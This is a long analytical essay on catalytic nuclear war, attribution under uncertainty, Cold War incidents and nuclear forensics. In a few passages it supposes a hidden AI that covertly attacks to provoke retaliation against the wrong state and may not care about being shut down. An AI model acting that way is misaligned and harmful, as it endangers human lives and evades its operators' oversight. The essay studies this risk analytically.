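Some improvements in a defender's information always strengthen deterrence. Reducing false alarms does, and so does detecting attacks that the defender had been missing, if it can also tell who launched them.

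But detecting more attacks can backfire when the new detections are hard to attribute. The researchers show this with a hypothetical case in which Israel or Saudi Arabia might attack Iran, and Iran retaliates when it is more than 75% sure who attacked. At first, Iran misses a third of the attacks by each country. The other Israeli attacks all look Israeli, while a third of all Saudi attacks look Israeli and a third are clearly Saudi. Given the chance, Israel attacks 80% of the time and Saudi Arabia 50%. An attack that looks Israeli is therefore Israeli 76% of the time, just enough for Iran to retaliate.

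Iran then learns to detect every Israeli attack, but the ones it used to miss now look Saudi.

1. At the old rates of attack, an attack that looks Saudi is Saudi only 38% of the time. Iran stops retaliating against Saudi Arabia.
2. Saudi Arabia has nothing to fear after such a signal, so it attacks whenever it can.
3. A third of these extra Saudi attacks look Israeli, so an attack that looks Israeli is now Israeli only 62% of the time. Iran stops retaliating against Israel too.
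4. Israel also attacks whenever it can.

Iran detects more attacks than before and deters none of them.

A second example has one attacker, North Korea, and a defender that sometimes sees attacks where there are none. The defender learns that only North Korea uses a certain snippet of code. Finding the snippet proves that North Korea attacked, but it appears in only a quarter of attacks. When it is missing, the defender considers a false alarm more likely than before and retaliates less often. As a result, North Korea's rate of attack rises from 25% to 33%.

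Baliga and colleagues count the weaker deterrence as a loss if being attacked is harmful enough. For catalytic war, mistaken retaliation matters at least as much. In their example, the defender punishes North Korea for an attack that never happened in 12.5% of plays of the game before the discovery and 5.6% after it. A government that looked for signs that its rival had ordered a strike, and hesitated when it found none, might similarly deter that rival a little less but be much harder to trick into a war.

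The researchers also ask what the defender should promise in advance. Promising to hit back harder after every attack would be a mistake. In their example, a defender that cannot commit in advance retaliates half the time, whether the signal is weak or strong, and the attacker always attacks. The best commitment is to retaliate three-quarters of the time after a strong signal and never after a weak one, and the probability of attack then falls to 25%. In the invented investigation, a doctrine of holding a state responsible for any weapon traced to its arsenal would do the reverse, because it would treat debris that fits two explanations as proof of one.

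### An attacker who wants the wrong party punished

In this model, an attacker imitates someone else to avoid punishment and gains nothing when the defender punishes the scapegoat. A catalyst attacks to provoke that punishment. It would therefore strike in some cases where an ordinary attacker would not expect to benefit, and it would prefer a scapegoat that the victim is ready to retaliate against.

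Some attackers in the model also gain so much by attacking that even certain punishment would not stop them. Better attribution cannot deter them, though it can still save an innocent state from retaliation. A hidden AI might well be this kind of attacker because it has no cities to threaten. Its operators could shut it down if they found it, but whether it would care is unknown.

The model's defender also knows the full list of possible attackers, so it cannot make the mistake of leaving one out.

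The game also stops after the first retaliation. The researchers suggest that in a longer game misattribution might act as a "firewall" against escalation, because a country hit in error might not know who had hit it. This is plausible for cyberattacks. But a government that retaliates with nuclear missiles for the destruction of a base will probably say so, and the innocent country will know whom to hit back.

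Another model, in Baliga and Sjöström's *The Strategy of Manipulating Conflict*, includes a third party that wants a conflict. Two leaders, each unsure how aggressive the other is, choose between a hawkish and a dovish course. Before they choose, an extremist with influence in one country sends a public message, which in practice might be a provocative visit or an act of violence. If each leader's best reply to aggression is aggression, a hawkish extremist can push both towards conflict.

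The extremist speaks up when the leader of its own country is inclined to peace but would turn hawkish out of fear. The other leader knows this, expects the fear to work, and becomes hawkish too. The extremist's silence also does harm, because it suggests that the first leader may be a hawk who needs no pushing. Both leaders would be better off without the extremist. It succeeds even though both know who it is and what it wants, so identifying a catalyst might not be enough to stop the escalation it had started.

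The model's main example is the attack on the Indian parliament in December 2001 by militants sponsored by Pakistan's intelligence agency. India mobilised for war, and Pakistan moved troops from the Afghan border to face it. The two did not go to war, so the case fits the model only up to mobilisation.

In the same model, a hawkish extremist has no influence when the best reply to aggression is to back down. The extremist also cannot sway a leader who would lose too much by acting aggressively, whatever the other side does. Launching nuclear weapons at a country that can certainly retaliate would bring losses of that kind, while putting forces on alert would do the leader much less harm. Provocation should therefore be more likely to cause alerts than launches.

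### What a day's wait is worth

The threshold rule compares striking with never striking, but a government can also wait and strike tomorrow. Consider the victim that left the AI off its list of suspects and puts the probability p that state A is guilty at 93%. Suppose the benefit of striking a guilty state, B, is 1 and the loss from striking an innocent one, C, is 9. Striking today has an expected value of 0.93 − 0.62 = 0.31. If investigators were certain to identify the attacker by tomorrow, the victim would strike only a guilty state, and the expected value would be 0.93. Waiting is therefore worth 0.62, which equals (1 − p)C, the expected loss from hitting an innocent country.

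Investigators will seldom learn everything in a day. If they have a one in three chance of doing so, waiting a day is worth a third as much, or 0.21. Striking today makes sense only if the delay would lose the victim more than a fifth of the value of punishing its attacker. At 99% confidence, waiting a day is worth only 0.03, so waiting becomes less valuable as the evidence improves.

Leaving the AI off the list of suspects distorts this calculation too. The victim thinks its chance of error is 7%, when it would be 14% with the AI included. It therefore crosses the threshold for retaliation too early and underestimates the risk of striking at once by about half.

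The harm from waiting a day depends first on whether the victim could still retaliate, which survivable forces would ensure, and then on whether delayed punishment would keep its value. A Lowy Institute commentator, writing about *A House of Dynamite*, a 2025 film in which a single missile of unknown origin heads for Chicago, saw virtually no chance that the United States would fail to identify the sender within hours, days or weeks. The guilty state would still be destroyed, only later. NTI, a group that works to reduce nuclear risks, also holds in *Breaking Down A HOUSE OF DYNAMITE* that the president could wait for a single missile to land. Waiting would be much more dangerous if the real attacker had more weapons and meant to use them, although hitting the wrong country would not stop the next attack.

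Since 1979 the United States has kept the option of launching its missiles within about 30 minutes of reliable warning, before an enemy's arrive, which leaves the president little time to decide. In *Prove It Before You Use It*, Falcone, Rodriguez Cefalu and colleagues (2023) propose replacing this with "decide under attack", a posture first suggested by James Winnefeld, a retired admiral. The president could order a delayed strike and cancel it if the warning proved false. They cite simulations in which hundreds of American missiles in silos survive a first strike, which weakens the original reason for launching quickly.

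Their proposal deals mainly with false warnings, including ones that a terrorist group might fake to start a catalytic war. It would help less after a real explosion of unknown origin, when nobody doubts that an attack took place. The delayed order also goes ahead if the president dies or loses contact. That reassures a government worried about its ability to retaliate, but it would be dangerous if the order named the wrong country. They acknowledge one version of this danger, in which an enemy fakes a signal convincingly and then cuts communications.

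The best argument against waiting is that a suspect's fear of being blamed could start a version of Kahn's chain of precautions. *The Game Theory of House of Dynamite* (2025), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, uses Russia as its example. If Russia believes that Washington blames it, Russia expects retaliation and mobilises. Washington may then strike first, even if it never thought Russia was guilty.

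Survivable forces weaken this spiral, as they do Kahn's. The argument also leaves Washington without a clear target. If the president does not know whether the missile came from Russia, China or North Korea, striking one of them at once has a good chance of starting the war that delay might start. It does show that waiting in silence is dangerous, and a government that wants time should tell its suspects that it has not decided who attacked and is not about to fire. The blog post accepts that someone could break the spiral, at some risk to their own side.

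A president would also come under immense pressure at home to "look strong", according to NTI. In the calculation above, this pressure counts as a harm for each day without retaliation. At 93% confidence, with a one in three chance of learning who attacked by tomorrow, that daily harm would have to exceed 0.21 to justify striking today. If the true probability was 86% rather than 93%, retaliation would do more harm than good on the evidence, and a leader who struck anyway to relieve the political pressure would run a 14% chance of attacking the wrong party.

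Such pressure may be more likely to lead to a smaller strike. If a limited reply has a value of 0.5 against the guilty state and −1 against an innocent one, it is worthwhile above 67% confidence in the attacker's identity, so a victim who is 86% confident would use it. Baliga and colleagues warn that a weaker weapon can undermine deterrence because the defender may be tempted to use it where it would otherwise have used the stronger one. After a misattributed nuclear strike, the greater worry is that a government with too little evidence for full retaliation would have enough for a limited strike. The innocent state would then have suffered an unprovoked attack, and might retaliate.

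Allies also add pressure, and how much depends on who decides whether to retaliate. *Collective deterrence as a classification problem* (Aambø, 2026) studies coalitions that jointly own their deterrent and have to choose a voting rule for using it. The choice involves a trade-off between credible deterrence and the risk of escalation.

Suppose four allies vote on whether to retaliate, and each independently votes yes 80% of the time if the accused state is guilty and 10% of the time if it is innocent. If one vote is enough, the alliance punishes a guilty state almost every time, but it also strikes an innocent one 34% of the time. If all four must agree, it strikes an innocent state only once in 10,000 cases, but lets a guilty one escape 59% of the time. Real allies share intelligence and tend to suspect the same states, so their votes would not be independent. If none of them had thought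 of the real culprit, even requiring a unanimous vote would do little to protect an innocent state.

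## Provocation fears and misread events from 1970 to 1998

No government has had to decide whether to retaliate for a nuclear explosion of unknown origin, so nobody can check these thresholds against a real case. Officials have faced parts of the problem, though. In 1970 Soviet diplomats asked the United States to plan for an attack by a third party. In 1979 an American satellite recorded what looked like a secret nuclear explosion. In 1995 Russian radar crews thought a research rocket might be an American missile, and in 1998 American officials wondered whether Iraq was behind break-ins to military computers.

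All four episodes ended without a war, which limits what anyone can learn from them. If a misread event had led to nuclear war, few historians might have survived to record it. If officials caught a mistake early and kept it secret, the records may still be closed. Even if the four cases were a fair sample, their peaceful endings would be weak evidence of safety, because four cases that each had a 53% chance of ending in war would all end peacefully about one time in twenty. The cases are more useful as evidence of how officials behaved, including whom they suspected first and how much they did before they learned what had happened.

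### The Soviet proposal of 1970

The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) opened in Helsinki in late 1969 and moved to Vienna in April 1970. Gerard Smith, director of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, led the American delegation, and Vladimir Semenov, a deputy foreign minister, led the Soviet one. On 30 April Smith reported that Semenov wanted agreement on precautions against accidental and unauthorised launches, on what to do if one happened, and on ways to reduce the chance of war "through provocative attack by a third party". Smith's summary appears in a note to the published text of his *Letter From the Chief of the Delegation* (1970), written to President Nixon a week later.

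Semenov's only concrete example was a geographic limit on patrols by missile submarines. Smith's summary includes no reason for it, but such a limit would help in the case Kahn described, where an unidentified submarine destroys cities with missiles. If American and Soviet submarines kept to agreed waters, a missile fired from outside them would more likely have come from someone else. The limit would also have kept American submarines further from the Soviet coast, which Moscow wanted anyway.

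Semenov did not name the third party in this summary, but China was an obvious candidate. Soviet and Chinese troops had fought on their border in March 1969, and China launched its first satellite on 24 April 1970, six days before Smith's report, on a rocket derived from a military missile. Nixon's staff made the connection too. The State Department Office of the Historian's *Index* to the published records of the talks lists provocative attacks under China and cites three National Security Council memoranda. Kahn had picked China as the most likely ambitious catalyst ten years earlier.

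The American delegation planned to reply in May, but Washington told it to revise the draft first to avoid any "implication of possible establishment of joint systems" for dealing with accidental or unauthorised launches. The instruction appears in a footnote to the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's *The "Launch on Warning" Question in the First Phase of SALT* (1973), an internal history of a dispute that broke out at the same time.

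The dispute began on 27 April, when Semenov remarked that an enemy attacking missile silos might find them empty, because early warning would let the defender launch its missiles first. On 12 May Smith asked whether this meant a government should launch on "possibly fallible" signals before it had any other evidence of an attack. He said the United States wanted survivable forces so that it would never have to do so.

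The question annoyed General Nikolai Ogarkov, the senior Soviet officer at the talks. He told his American counterpart privately that a military man should know the answer, and claimed that the Soviets had been using training doctrine from American manuals. The American delegation concluded that the Soviets might wrongly believe the United States planned to launch on warning.

Semenov then cited a remark by Melvin Laird, the US defense secretary, as a sign that the Americans had considered the policy. Smith answered on 19 May with Laird's statement to a Senate subcommittee that launching on warning was "a very dangerous strategy", and invited the Soviets to make a similar statement. Semenov thanked him for the clarification, and a Soviet official later said that Moscow considered the matter closed. The agency's history records no matching Soviet promise.

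This argument matters as much for a catalytic war as the one about third parties. Each government suspected that the other might fire on a warning alone, which would have made it far more likely that a country would retaliate before a mistake could be corrected. Clearing up the misunderstanding on one side took about three weeks of talks. The talks were under strain because American troops had just entered Cambodia, and Smith thought that the Kremlin must have been tempted to suspend them. The reassurance did not last, because the United States has kept the option of launching on warning since 1979.

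### Kissinger puts the idea aside

At a concert in Vienna in July 1970, Semenov passed Smith a note that went further than his April remarks. Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, raised it with Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador. According to the American record, *Memorandum of Conversation*, published by the State Department's Office of the Historian, Kissinger said the note seemed "almost to suggest a form of alliance" against countries that had committed provocative acts. He later wrote in his memoirs that the Soviets had proposed joint steps to prevent a provocative attack and, if that failed, joint retaliation against the guilty country.

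Kissinger expected no great difficulty with the technical question of how each government would notify the other of an accident. He thought the political side would be a significant change in the international order since the war, and he wanted to discuss it separately.

Dobrynin backed away from the wording. He said he had doubted it himself, because people might read too much into it, and that Moscow would drop any clause that offended the Americans. But he also said an agreement on provocative attack was the major political fact for the Soviet Union. Kissinger did not refuse in this conversation. He replied that such an important matter belonged at a higher level than SALT, and when he suggested a way to take it there, Dobrynin changed the subject to the Middle East.

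The American reluctance had much to do with China. Nixon was in no hurry to reach détente with Moscow, partly because he wanted to approach China first, according to *The New Balance in Asia*. On 1 July he told a television interviewer that the Sino-Soviet quarrel made Moscow easier to handle. A pact against "provocative" states would have ended any advantage he could gain from that quarrel. It might also have alarmed Britain and France, whose own nuclear weapons Moscow could one day call provocative.

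Another objection to any pact of this kind is that a promise to punish whoever stages a provocation is most useful to a government that already wants to punish someone. In 1969 Soviet officials had sounded out foreign reactions to a possible strike on China's nuclear sites. Under a joint retaliation pact, an unexplained explosion that looked Chinese could have brought American support for such a strike, which would have given Moscow a reason to stage one, as in Kahn's "arranged accident." Two governments that suspect the same country are also unlikely to correct each other's mistakes.

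Cameron (2020) argues in *What History Can Teach* that Washington and Moscow used arms control to contain challenges to their joint dominance as well as to stabilise their own rivalry. The Soviet note fits his account very well. Nixon's government partly shared the worry about third countries. The source notes in *Round Two at Vienna*, from the State Department's Office of the Historian, record that in June 1970 Nixon wrote "very significant! China" beside Kissinger's report that the Soviets would accept missile defences limited to stopping third-country attacks. Washington was willing to defend itself against China on its own, but not to promise to act against it alongside the Soviet Union.

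The 1970 proposal is evidence only about fears, because no attack took place. It does show that the Soviet Union took the idea seriously enough to press it for months in its most important negotiation. It is uncertain whether Soviet leaders feared a Chinese plot or mainly wanted to isolate China, and records of their deliberations would be the best evidence.

### What survived in 1971 and 1973

The technical half of the problem went as Kissinger had expected. On 30 September 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union signed an agreement on reducing the risk of nuclear war and another on improving the hot line between them.

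Under the first agreement, each side promised to maintain its safeguards against accidental and unauthorised use, and to notify the other at once of an accident, an unauthorised act or "any other unexplained incident" that might involve a nuclear detonation and could create a risk of war. It must also do so if its warning systems detect unidentified objects, or if it sees signs of interference with those systems or their communications. Each side must announce in advance any missile launch that will go beyond its territory towards the other. In other unexplained nuclear incidents, each must act to reduce the chance that the other misreads its actions, and may ask for information.

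The word "unexplained" in the agreement covers a catalyst's bomb, although the text does not mention China, a third party or joint retaliation. The duty to notify begins before anyone knows who was responsible, and the parties do not have to agree on a culprit afterwards. This resembles the mutual reassurance Schelling had suggested. The clause on interference would also help against Johnson's double-sided deception, because it obliges both governments to report the tampering.

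A guilty government could send the same message as an innocent one, however, so the agreement helps most when the accused government can add something the victim can check, such as the location of its submarines. The agreement also bound only two countries. The Soviet Union signed similar agreements with France in 1976 and Britain in 1977, but none of them covered a rocket launched by a state without such an agreement, like the one Russia detected in 1995.

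Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, revived the political half in 1972 by offering Nixon a treaty in which the two countries would renounce the use of nuclear weapons against each other. Kissinger did not want to weaken the American promise to defend NATO with nuclear weapons, so he reworked the offer into a vaguer agreement with help from the British diplomat Thomas Brimelow. Nixon and Brezhnev signed the Agreement on the Prevention of Nuclear War in Washington on 22 June 1973.

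Its fourth article comes closest to what Semenov had asked for. If relations between other countries appear to risk a nuclear war involving the two parties, the two must "immediately enter into urgent consultations" and try to avert it. This would apply if a third country's attack threatened to draw them in. Neither government has to join the other in punishing the attacker, and a separate article protects the right of self-defence and existing obligations to allies.

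The United States and the Soviet Union had promised to consult each other urgently only four months before Egypt and Syria attacked Israel in October 1973. Kissinger flew to Moscow during the war to agree on terms for a ceasefire. But when Brezhnev hinted a few days later that he might send troops alone, the United States raised the alert level of its forces worldwide overnight without warning him first. The Americans wanted the Soviets to notice the alert, and it apparently had the effect they wanted, but they had used their nuclear forces to send a message despite the promise to consult. If a catalyst had set off an explosion that night, both sides would already have been suspicious and American forces already on alert.

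### The flash of 22 September 1979

The United States built the Vela satellites to detect nuclear tests. On 22 September 1979 two light sensors on one of them, Vela 6911, recorded a double flash somewhere over the southern Atlantic or Indian Ocean. A nuclear explosion in the air produces this pattern because the fireball flashes, dims for an instant and brightens again. The signal seemed to come from an area 3,000 miles across that included the tip of Africa, according to documents posted by the National Security Archive (2006), a research group in Washington.

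The first experts to study the flash thought it was a bomb. A CIA-sponsored panel concluded in October 1979 that it was probably a nuclear test, in a report that Burr and Cohen (2016) published with *New Evidence on 22 September 1979 Vela Event*. A second panel, set up by the White House, came to the opposite conclusion in mid-1980.

The White House panel doubted that the flash was a nuclear explosion mainly because the satellite's two sensors, which should have recorded a distant explosion in much the same way, gave different readings during the second pulse. As Wright and De Geer (2017) explain in *The 22 September 1979 Vela Incident*, the panel thought it more likely that a small meteoroid had hit the satellite and that sunlight had reflected off the debris. Debris close to the satellite could look brighter to one sensor than to the other. American aircraft had also searched for fallout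 without finding any that settled the matter.

Many officials and scientists disagreed. One senior intelligence official called the panel's study a "whitewash" influenced by "political considerations", according to a 1980 document described in the archive's announcement, which History News Network reposted. The suspects were Israel, perhaps with South African help, or South Africa itself. President Jimmy Carter wrote in his diary in February 1980 that his scientists increasingly believed Israel had tested a bomb at sea off southern Africa. His government never said so publicly. An accusation would have endangered American aid to Israel in an election year, less than a year after Carter had helped negotiate Israel's peace treaty with Egypt.

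The motive does not prove the official's charge, because the mismatch between the sensors was real and could trouble a scientist with no interest in Israel. But the people who received each new piece of evidence already had reasons to prefer one answer, as they would after an explosion in a crisis. In 1979 they had reasons to prefer doubt, whereas with American soldiers dead and a hostile rival on alert, they would have reasons to prefer a quick accusation.

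Errors can also arise when a summary presents an assumption as a conclusion. In December 1979, US intelligence agencies wrote a joint memorandum on who might have been responsible for the flash of 22 September. They assumed that it was a nuclear explosion because the National Security Council had asked them to, according to the catalogue entry for the Wilson Center Digital Archive's *The 22 September 1979 Event* (1979). In another entry, for what appears to be the same memorandum, the archive's summary describes this as the agencies' conclusion. The cataloguing error did no harm decades later, but a minister who reads a one-line summary in a crisis could make the same mistake about an analysis of which rival might have carried out a strike.

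Later work has strengthened the case for a test. Wright and De Geer compared the signal with modern research on interplanetary dust and high-speed impacts, and judged the double flash consistent with a nuclear explosion. According to *The Vela Incident*, a Space.com article, they also noted that nobody had produced a model of how a meteoroid could have caused the signal. In 2018 they published a second paper on evidence from outside the satellite: radioactive iodine in the thyroids of Australian sheep, which could have come from fallout carried east by the wind, and underwater sounds recorded by listening stations that day. They argued that a test near the Prince Edward Islands, south-east of South Africa, would account for both.

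If they are right, a state exploded a nuclear weapon and has gone 47 years without an official finding against it. No government has claimed the test, and the United States has never formally said who was responsible. When South Africa disclosed its abandoned weapons programme in 1993, President F. W. de Klerk denied that the country had ever carried out a secret test.

This case is the best real evidence that concealment can succeed, but it makes concealment look easier than it would be for a catalytic attacker. The presumed tester chose an empty ocean, where there were no victims and little debris to collect, so much of the argument was about whether a bomb had exploded at all. Nobody would have that doubt about a destroyed military base. The investigators also had a short list of plausible suspects from the start, and many of them privately thought they knew the answer within months. They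 had trouble proving it, and the government was undecided about whether it wanted proof.

If the Vela flash was a nuclear test, the tester wanted nobody to notice it. A catalyst needs the victim to notice the attack and accuse the wrong state, so the flash does not show whether a victim would blame a rival or how the later steps toward catalytic war would unfold.

### The Norwegian rocket of 25 January 1995

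Scientists from Norway and the United States launched a large research rocket from the Norwegian island of Andøya on 25 January 1995 to study the northern lights. It climbed to about 1,450 kilometres and came down near Spitsbergen after about 24 minutes. Russian early-warning radar detected it, and its early path looked to the operators like that of a missile from an American submarine in the Norwegian Sea.

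Norway had told Russia and other countries about the launch weeks in advance, but the message had not reached the radar crews. Scientists had launched many smaller rockets from Andøya without trouble, but this one flew much higher.

Russian planners thought a lone missile might be the start of an American attack, even though Kahn's arithmetic suggests that one missile would be a strange way for the United States to begin a war. A single warhead exploding at high altitude could disrupt radars and communications just before the main attack. An officer cannot tell in the first few minutes whether a launch is solitary or the first of many.

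Boris Yeltsin, Russia's president, said the next day that he had used his "nuclear briefcase" for the first time. The briefcase is a communications terminal that links the president to the military command during an attack warning. He said he had spoken with his defence officials and followed the rocket until the end of its flight. Within minutes the tracking data showed that the rocket was not heading for Russia, and the alarm ended.

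Specialists disagree about how dangerous those minutes were. Bruce Blair, a former American missile launch officer and later a leading critic of high alert, treated the incident as proof that Russia's ageing warning system could lead to a mistaken launch. Others, including Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, have been more sceptical, because an alert can routinely reach the briefcases long before anyone considers firing. According to some accounts, Russian submarines went to a higher state of readiness, but this is hard to confirm. Yeltsin was also fighting an unpopular war in Chechnya and may have welcomed a chance to look in command of a great power's weapons. Russia has not published the records of what the radar crews reported or what its leaders said to one another.

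Three of the five steps, the strike, the retaliation and the counter-strike, never happened, which can be read as reassuring. But an outside party had accidentally caused one nuclear power to suspect another, and the suspicion had reached the president in minutes. Norway was not hiding the launch and had even sent a letter about it, though for a short time that made no difference to the people watching the screens.

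Fairly good relations probably mattered a great deal. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an American attack has one chance in 100,000 of starting on any given day, and that a peaceful rocket resembling an attack appears once in ten years. A track that could be either is then about 27 times more likely to be the peaceful rocket. If a crisis raises the daily chance of an attack to one in 1,000, the same track is nearly four times more likely to be an attack. A catalyst who could arrange an ambiguous launch would therefore have better prospects in a crisis, although the launch would still need to stay ambiguous for longer than this one did.

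The 1971 agreement would have allowed Moscow to ask Washington what it knew, but its launch-notice rule did not bind Norway, which was not a party. Thirty years after Washington struck out a phrase that merely hinted at joint systems, the American and Russian governments agreed in 2000 to open a joint centre in Moscow. Officers from both countries were to share data on missile launches there, but the centre never opened.

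### Solar Sunrise, February 1998

In early February 1998, intruders began breaking into unclassified computers at American military bases. They used a known weakness in the Solaris operating system, which the Pentagon had failed to patch on many machines. The investigation became known as Solar Sunrise. The systems handled functions such as logistics, pay and administration. No nuclear weapon was involved, and Iraq, the main suspect, did not have one.

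Iraq was a suspect because the intrusions came while Saddam Hussein was obstructing United Nations weapons inspectors and the United States was sending ships, aircraft and troops to the Persian Gulf for a possible bombing campaign. An enemy might try to interfere with logistics computers at such a moment. Investigators also traced some of the traffic to an internet provider in the United Arab Emirates, which seemed to fit, but the intruders had only passed through it, as hackers often do to hide their location.

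On 25 February John Hamre, the deputy defense secretary, told reporters that the attack was the most organised and systematic the Pentagon had yet seen. The same day FBI agents searched the homes of two teenagers in northern California. In March Israeli police arrested their mentor, Ehud Tenenbaum, an 18-year-old who called himself the Analyzer and who, like the two teenagers, did not work for a government.

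Baliga and colleagues use the case as an example of blaming the wrong party. That fairly describes the early suspicion, but the Pentagon did not formally accuse Iraq and took no military action over the intrusions. The teenagers stayed hidden for a little over three weeks, and Iraq's involvement was never more than a working theory. They had concealed themselves fairly casually and had no wish to implicate anyone. Iraq came under suspicion because of the crisis at the time.

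On 23 February Kofi Annan, the UN secretary-general, reached an agreement with Saddam that put off the bombing. The FBI searched the two homes two days later. If American bombing had begun in the middle of the month, it might have started before investigators knew who had broken into the computers. The quarrel over inspections would have been the main reason for the bombing, but anyone arguing for a heavier opening attack could have cited the intrusions.

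But the stakes in the intrusions were low. No one had died, and the officials had nothing to lose by waiting for evidence, so their patience is weak evidence of how they would have behaved after a nuclear explosion. Even so, a weak clue raised suspicion within days, and it took police work to dispel it. The FBI could get court orders, monitor the traffic and visit suspects' homes in California, and the Israeli police were willing to make an arrest. If the trail had led into the command network of a hostile nuclear state, the investigators could have done none of these things without that state's consent.

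## What can be learned after a detonation, and how soon

A nuclear explosion would give investigators far more evidence than the hackers of 1998 did. Instruments in many countries would record its flash and shock waves, and the wind would carry its debris across borders. Nuclear forensics is the study of this evidence to work out what kind of weapon exploded and where its material came from. A government would know the size of the bomb within hours, but it might wait weeks for an idea of who had made it, and it would need other kinds of evidence to learn who had ordered its use.

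### The first hours

American GPS satellites carry sensors that detect nuclear explosions, so Washington would probably learn within minutes that one had happened and where. The flash also gives a first estimate of the yield (the energy released), because a larger bomb takes longer to produce its second pulse of light. Seismic waves reach a station 3,000 kilometres away in about six minutes, while low-frequency sound through the air takes about three hours. The international organisation for the 1996 nuclear test-ban treaty runs stations that detect both and shares the data with its member states, so no single government would control the basic facts.

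If the bomb came on a ballistic missile, early-warning satellites would probably show where the flight began. A launch from the rival's missile fields would be strong evidence that the weapon was the rival's, while a launch from the open sea would cast suspicion on every country with missile submarines. If the satellites detected no launch, the bomb came some other way, perhaps by truck, ship or low-flying cruise missile. A catalyst without ballistic missiles would have to use one of these methods, and investigators would have almost no evidence about the sender in the first hours.

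Weapon designers would also like to know how fast the chain reaction grew before the bomb blew itself apart, since that would help them identify the design sooner. The sensors on GPS satellites cannot measure this, according to the National Academies' *Restoring and Improving Nuclear Forensics to Support Attribution and Deterrence* (2021), a review requested by Congress of the American programme. The committee suggested putting new sensors on small satellites, balloons or commercial aircraft, but it was unclear whether any of these would work.

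*Nuclear Forensics*, a 2008 study by a joint working group of the American Physical Society and AAAS, estimates that emergency crews with basic radiation detectors could confirm a nuclear explosion within about an hour of reaching the edge of the damaged area. An explosion of a kiloton or more would be obvious from the destruction, but a bomb that failed and produced only a small blast could take longer to identify as nuclear.

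### Collecting the debris

The fireball vaporises the bomb. As the vapour cools, it condenses onto dust and melted rock. Some of this debris stays in the crater, some falls to the ground downwind, and some drifts away in the cloud. The crater would be too radioactive to enter for some time, so collectors would first sample the fallout downwind and send specially equipped aircraft through the cloud.

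Analysts need very little material. The American Physical Society and AAAS put the minimum at about a billionth of the atomic fragments that the explosion produces. A ten-kiloton bomb splits a little over half a kilogram of uranium or plutonium, so a billionth of the fragments weighs several hundred nanograms, much less than a grain of sand.

Where debris is collected matters more than how much is collected. Some elements condense early, at high temperatures, while volatile ones stay in the cloud longer. A sample from a single place therefore contains a skewed mixture, and analysts who relied on it would draw the wrong conclusions about the bomb. Collectors need samples from the air and from several parts of the fallout.

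In 2021 an Army unit was responsible for collecting samples on the ground in the United States. The rules made it optional for an Energy Department scientist to join the team, but the National Academies committee wanted one to go every time and choose where to sample. Soldiers, FBI agents and Energy Department staff practise this work in a recurring exercise called Prominent Hunt. The exercise can show that a team is able to find, pack and ship good samples, but the laboratory work that follows is slower.

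### What isotope ratios reveal

Isotopes are atoms of the same element that differ in weight. Ordinary chemical processing barely changes their proportions, so the proportions in bomb fuel depend mainly on how the fuel was made.

Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope that bombs need, and bomb-makers usually raise this to around 90%. The exact level and the traces of other isotopes vary with the enrichment plant and the mine. Uranium-236, for example, hardly exists in nature, so a significant amount suggests that some of the uranium was once in a reactor. The explosion also creates some uranium-236, which analysts have to subtract.

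Reactors make plutonium from uranium. The longer the fuel stays in the reactor, the larger the proportion of plutonium-240, an isotope that makes bombs harder to design. Plutonium made for weapons usually contains less than 7% plutonium-240, while plutonium from spent power-station fuel often contains more than 20%. The proportion can therefore distinguish a bomb made by a military programme from one made with stolen civilian material.

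Investigators can also measure how long ago plutonium was last purified. One isotope, plutonium-241, decays into americium-241 with a half-life of about 14 years. Purification removes the americium, which then starts to build up again. About six atoms of americium-241 for every ten of plutonium-241 mean that about ten years have passed. If a country stopped producing plutonium decades ago, a sample purified ten years ago is unlikely to be new material from its reactors, although it might be old material that somebody purified again.

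The American Physical Society and AAAS acknowledged that none of these measurements is as specific as a fingerprint or a DNA sample. The measurements usually rule broad classes of source in or out. When the working group wrote, seven countries had exploded a plutonium bomb and another six had enough reactor-grade plutonium for one, so finding plutonium would have narrowed the possible sources to about thirteen countries. Finding uranium would have narrowed them much less, because more than forty countries had enough highly enriched uranium for at least one weapon. Several countries have since given up their enriched uranium.

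The design can narrow the list further. A compact warhead with thermonuclear fuel comes from an advanced state programme, whereas almost anyone with enough material might attempt a crude device. To work out the design from debris, scientists guess at one, simulate its explosion, compare the result with the samples, and revise the guess. Their computer programs were built for the opposite problem, predicting how a known bomb will explode. The National Research Council's *Nuclear Forensics* (2010) noted that full results from American nuclear tests took months, even though the laboratories already knew what they had exploded.

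### Finding a match

To name a country, analysts must compare the debris with material whose origin they know. Hostile nuclear powers do not share samples of their weapons. The United States collected fallout from foreign atmospheric tests, but the last such test was China's in 1980. Warheads designed since then have left little or no fallout to compare.

An international database would help, and the National Research Council committee supported the idea but listed three problems. Countries choose whether to take part and what to share, which biases the collection. Some entries may be false, by mistake or on purpose. And if the shared data disagreed with America's own, Washington would find it harder to persuade others of its conclusion.

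Without reference samples, analysts may try to identify a source by elimination, which works only if their list of possible sources is complete. In early 2005 American officials told reporters that uranium from Libya's abandoned weapons programme had almost certainly come from North Korea. According to press accounts, the officials had no North Korean sample to compare it with and had relied partly on ruling out other known sources. Later accounts said the uranium had gone to Pakistan before it reached Libya, so even a correct finding about its origin would not have shown who sold it to Libya.

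In principle, a catalyst might try to imitate features of another country's material. Imitation becomes harder as analysts compare more independent features, and it would also have to fit whatever the police and intelligence services found.

### The Soviet test of 1949 and the Chinese test of 1964

The Soviet Union exploded its first atomic bomb in Kazakhstan on 29 August 1949 without announcing it. Five days later, an American weather plane flying between Japan and Alaska picked up unusual radioactivity on its filter papers. More flights followed, and laboratories identified debris from a plutonium explosion. A panel of senior scientists reviewed the work on 19 September and agreed that a bomb had exploded between 26 and 29 August, somewhere on the Asian mainland between the longitudes of Moscow and Kamchatka.

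President Truman announced the Soviet test on 23 September, 25 days after it happened. The world learned of it from him rather than from Moscow, as The National Interest's *The Evolving Missions of Technical Nuclear Forensics* recounts. The Soviet news agency replied two days later with a statement that mentioned large blasting works and claimed that the country had possessed the secret of the bomb since 1947.

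This was fast for a detection system that had only just begun operating. But an estimated location covering most of Asia was good enough only because a single government in that area could have built a bomb. In 1949 the scientists had to establish that an explosion had taken place and roughly when, but almost nobody needed them to say whose it was.

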